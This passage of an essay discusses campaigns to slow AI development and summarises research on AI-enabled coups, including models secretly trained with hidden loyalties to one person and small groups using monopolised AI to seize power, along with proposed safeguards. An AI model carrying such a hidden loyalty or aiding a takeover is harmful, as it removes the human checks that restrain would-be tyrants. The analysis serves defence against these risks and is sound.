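In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly. Those who said too fast did not need a moral conversion to reach that view, and may fear for their jobs or their children as much as for humanity. Like the people who told Gallup they would pay to fight global warming, they favour restraint in principle, but the pollsters did not ask what they would give up for it, such as a cheaper or better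 assistant at work.

The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, would give the public a veto. It calls for a ban on developing AI that far surpasses humans until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon, but the companies developing AI did not stop. The statement does not explain how anyone would measure buy-in or which countries' citizens would have to agree.

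Public opposition has been more successful at blocking specific proposals. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on US states enforcing their own AI laws. Parents' groups, state officials of both parties and many others objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. This was not purely a popular victory, because governors and state attorneys general were defending their own powers. It was also incomplete, because that December Trump signed an order directing his administration to challenge state AI laws in court.

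OpenAI also changed course in May 2025, when it dropped a plan to free its business from the control of the non-profit that had founded it. The company said it had listened to civic leaders and to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Former employees and charities had campaigned against the plan, but the attorneys general probably had more influence because they had the legal power to obstruct it.

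### Campaigners and insiders

People who want AI companies to slow down can try to rouse the public or persuade those in charge. Insiders are fewer and better informed than the public. They know which tests a model failed, and a company that depends on a few hundred leading researchers cannot easily replace them. Less than two months after the July letter, they had won their chief executives' public support for a slower pace.

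But insiders usually own shares in the companies they would have to restrain, and they may lose their influence if they press too hard. They can also persuade themselves that their own company should build a dangerous system rather than leave it to a rival. So far they have won a voluntary accord and a 14-day wait, both of which the companies could easily tolerate.

A mass campaign can threaten politicians with defeat, which matters if only a law can bind every company. It can also unite people who agree on little else. But it needs a simple demand, such as "Stop", and a 75-day wait before one model helps to train another is too complicated to rally a crowd. Public anger might also produce rules against familiar annoyances such as fake videos while leaving the training of the most dangerous systems unregulated. If one party adopts the cause, the other may come to oppose it.

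The events of September suggest that each route can help the other. On 8 September a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His post had 172 million views, according to *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026). Amodei published his first essay four days later. He wrote that he had reached his view over several months, so Coxon may not have changed Amodei's mind, but the attention probably made it easier for rival executives to agree in public. Coxon mattered because he was an insider, but he had this effect only because many people outside the industry were willing to listen.

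### Rulers who need fewer people

All these forms of pressure depend on powerful people needing the cooperation of others. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this need. A leader who seizes power has always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the country. In August 1991 the plotters against Gorbachev had the nuclear briefcases, but an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If machines could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would not have to persuade people to do it.

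AI would also make a plot easier to keep secret. Suppose each person who knows of a plot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it. A plot involving 10,000 people then has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of staying secret. If AI does most of the work and only 100 people know, the chance of staying secret is about 90 per cent.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three routes to such a coup. The head of a government or company could replace staff with AI systems openly loyal to him. Someone inside a company could secretly train a model to serve him, and the hidden loyalty might then pass into the systems that governments and armies buy. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan, persuade and break into computers better than the group's opponents can.

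The argument depends on AI that can replace nearly all the people a ruler needs. Current systems write software and carry out long office tasks, but replacing an army would also require machines that can hold a street or repair a vehicle. A coup might require less, however, if AI could paralyse the government's communications and a few loyal troops could handle the physical tasks.

Making ten million people more moral does little to stop a lone attacker, but it has helped to limit tyrants, because a tyrant needs many people and some of them may refuse. If AI replaced those people, that protection would disappear. The dispositions of a few AI models would matter more than those of the soldiers they replaced, and a handful of companies would choose the models' dispositions.

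### Guarding against a takeover

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train their models to refuse to help with a coup, and to let outside experts check the models for hidden loyalties. They say security should be strong enough to stop even senior staff from tampering with a model. They also want governments to require military AI to obey the law, and legislatures and courts to oversee how officials use it.

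A model's refusal would be less dependable than that of many soldiers. If 10,000 soldiers each decide for themselves, some will probably refuse an illegal order. Ten thousand copies of one model are likely to nearly all refuse or nearly all obey, and one act of tampering could change them all. It therefore makes sense for a government to buy military AI from several companies, as the three researchers recommend, because the plotters would then have to corrupt several models.

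They also want companies to share their most powerful capabilities with several independent groups, so that nobody has a monopoly. This is in tension with the case for chokepoints. Limiting a dangerous model to fewer people reduces the number who can misuse it, but gives those few more power over everybody else. Sharing with a legislature, courts and rival companies is a reasonable compromise because it creates checks without putting the model on the internet, though it would still require a leader to give access to people who could oppose him.

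Companies can also refuse customers. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by designating it a supply chain risk. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, and nearly a thousand of their employees urged them not to loosen their own restrictions. One company's refusal is a weak safeguard if the government can buy the same technology from another.

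The agreement between Trump and Xi that Bessent described would keep a human involved in every major military operation. That could prevent a machine from starting a war by mistake, but it would do much less to prevent a coup, because the only human involved could be the leader who ordered the coup.
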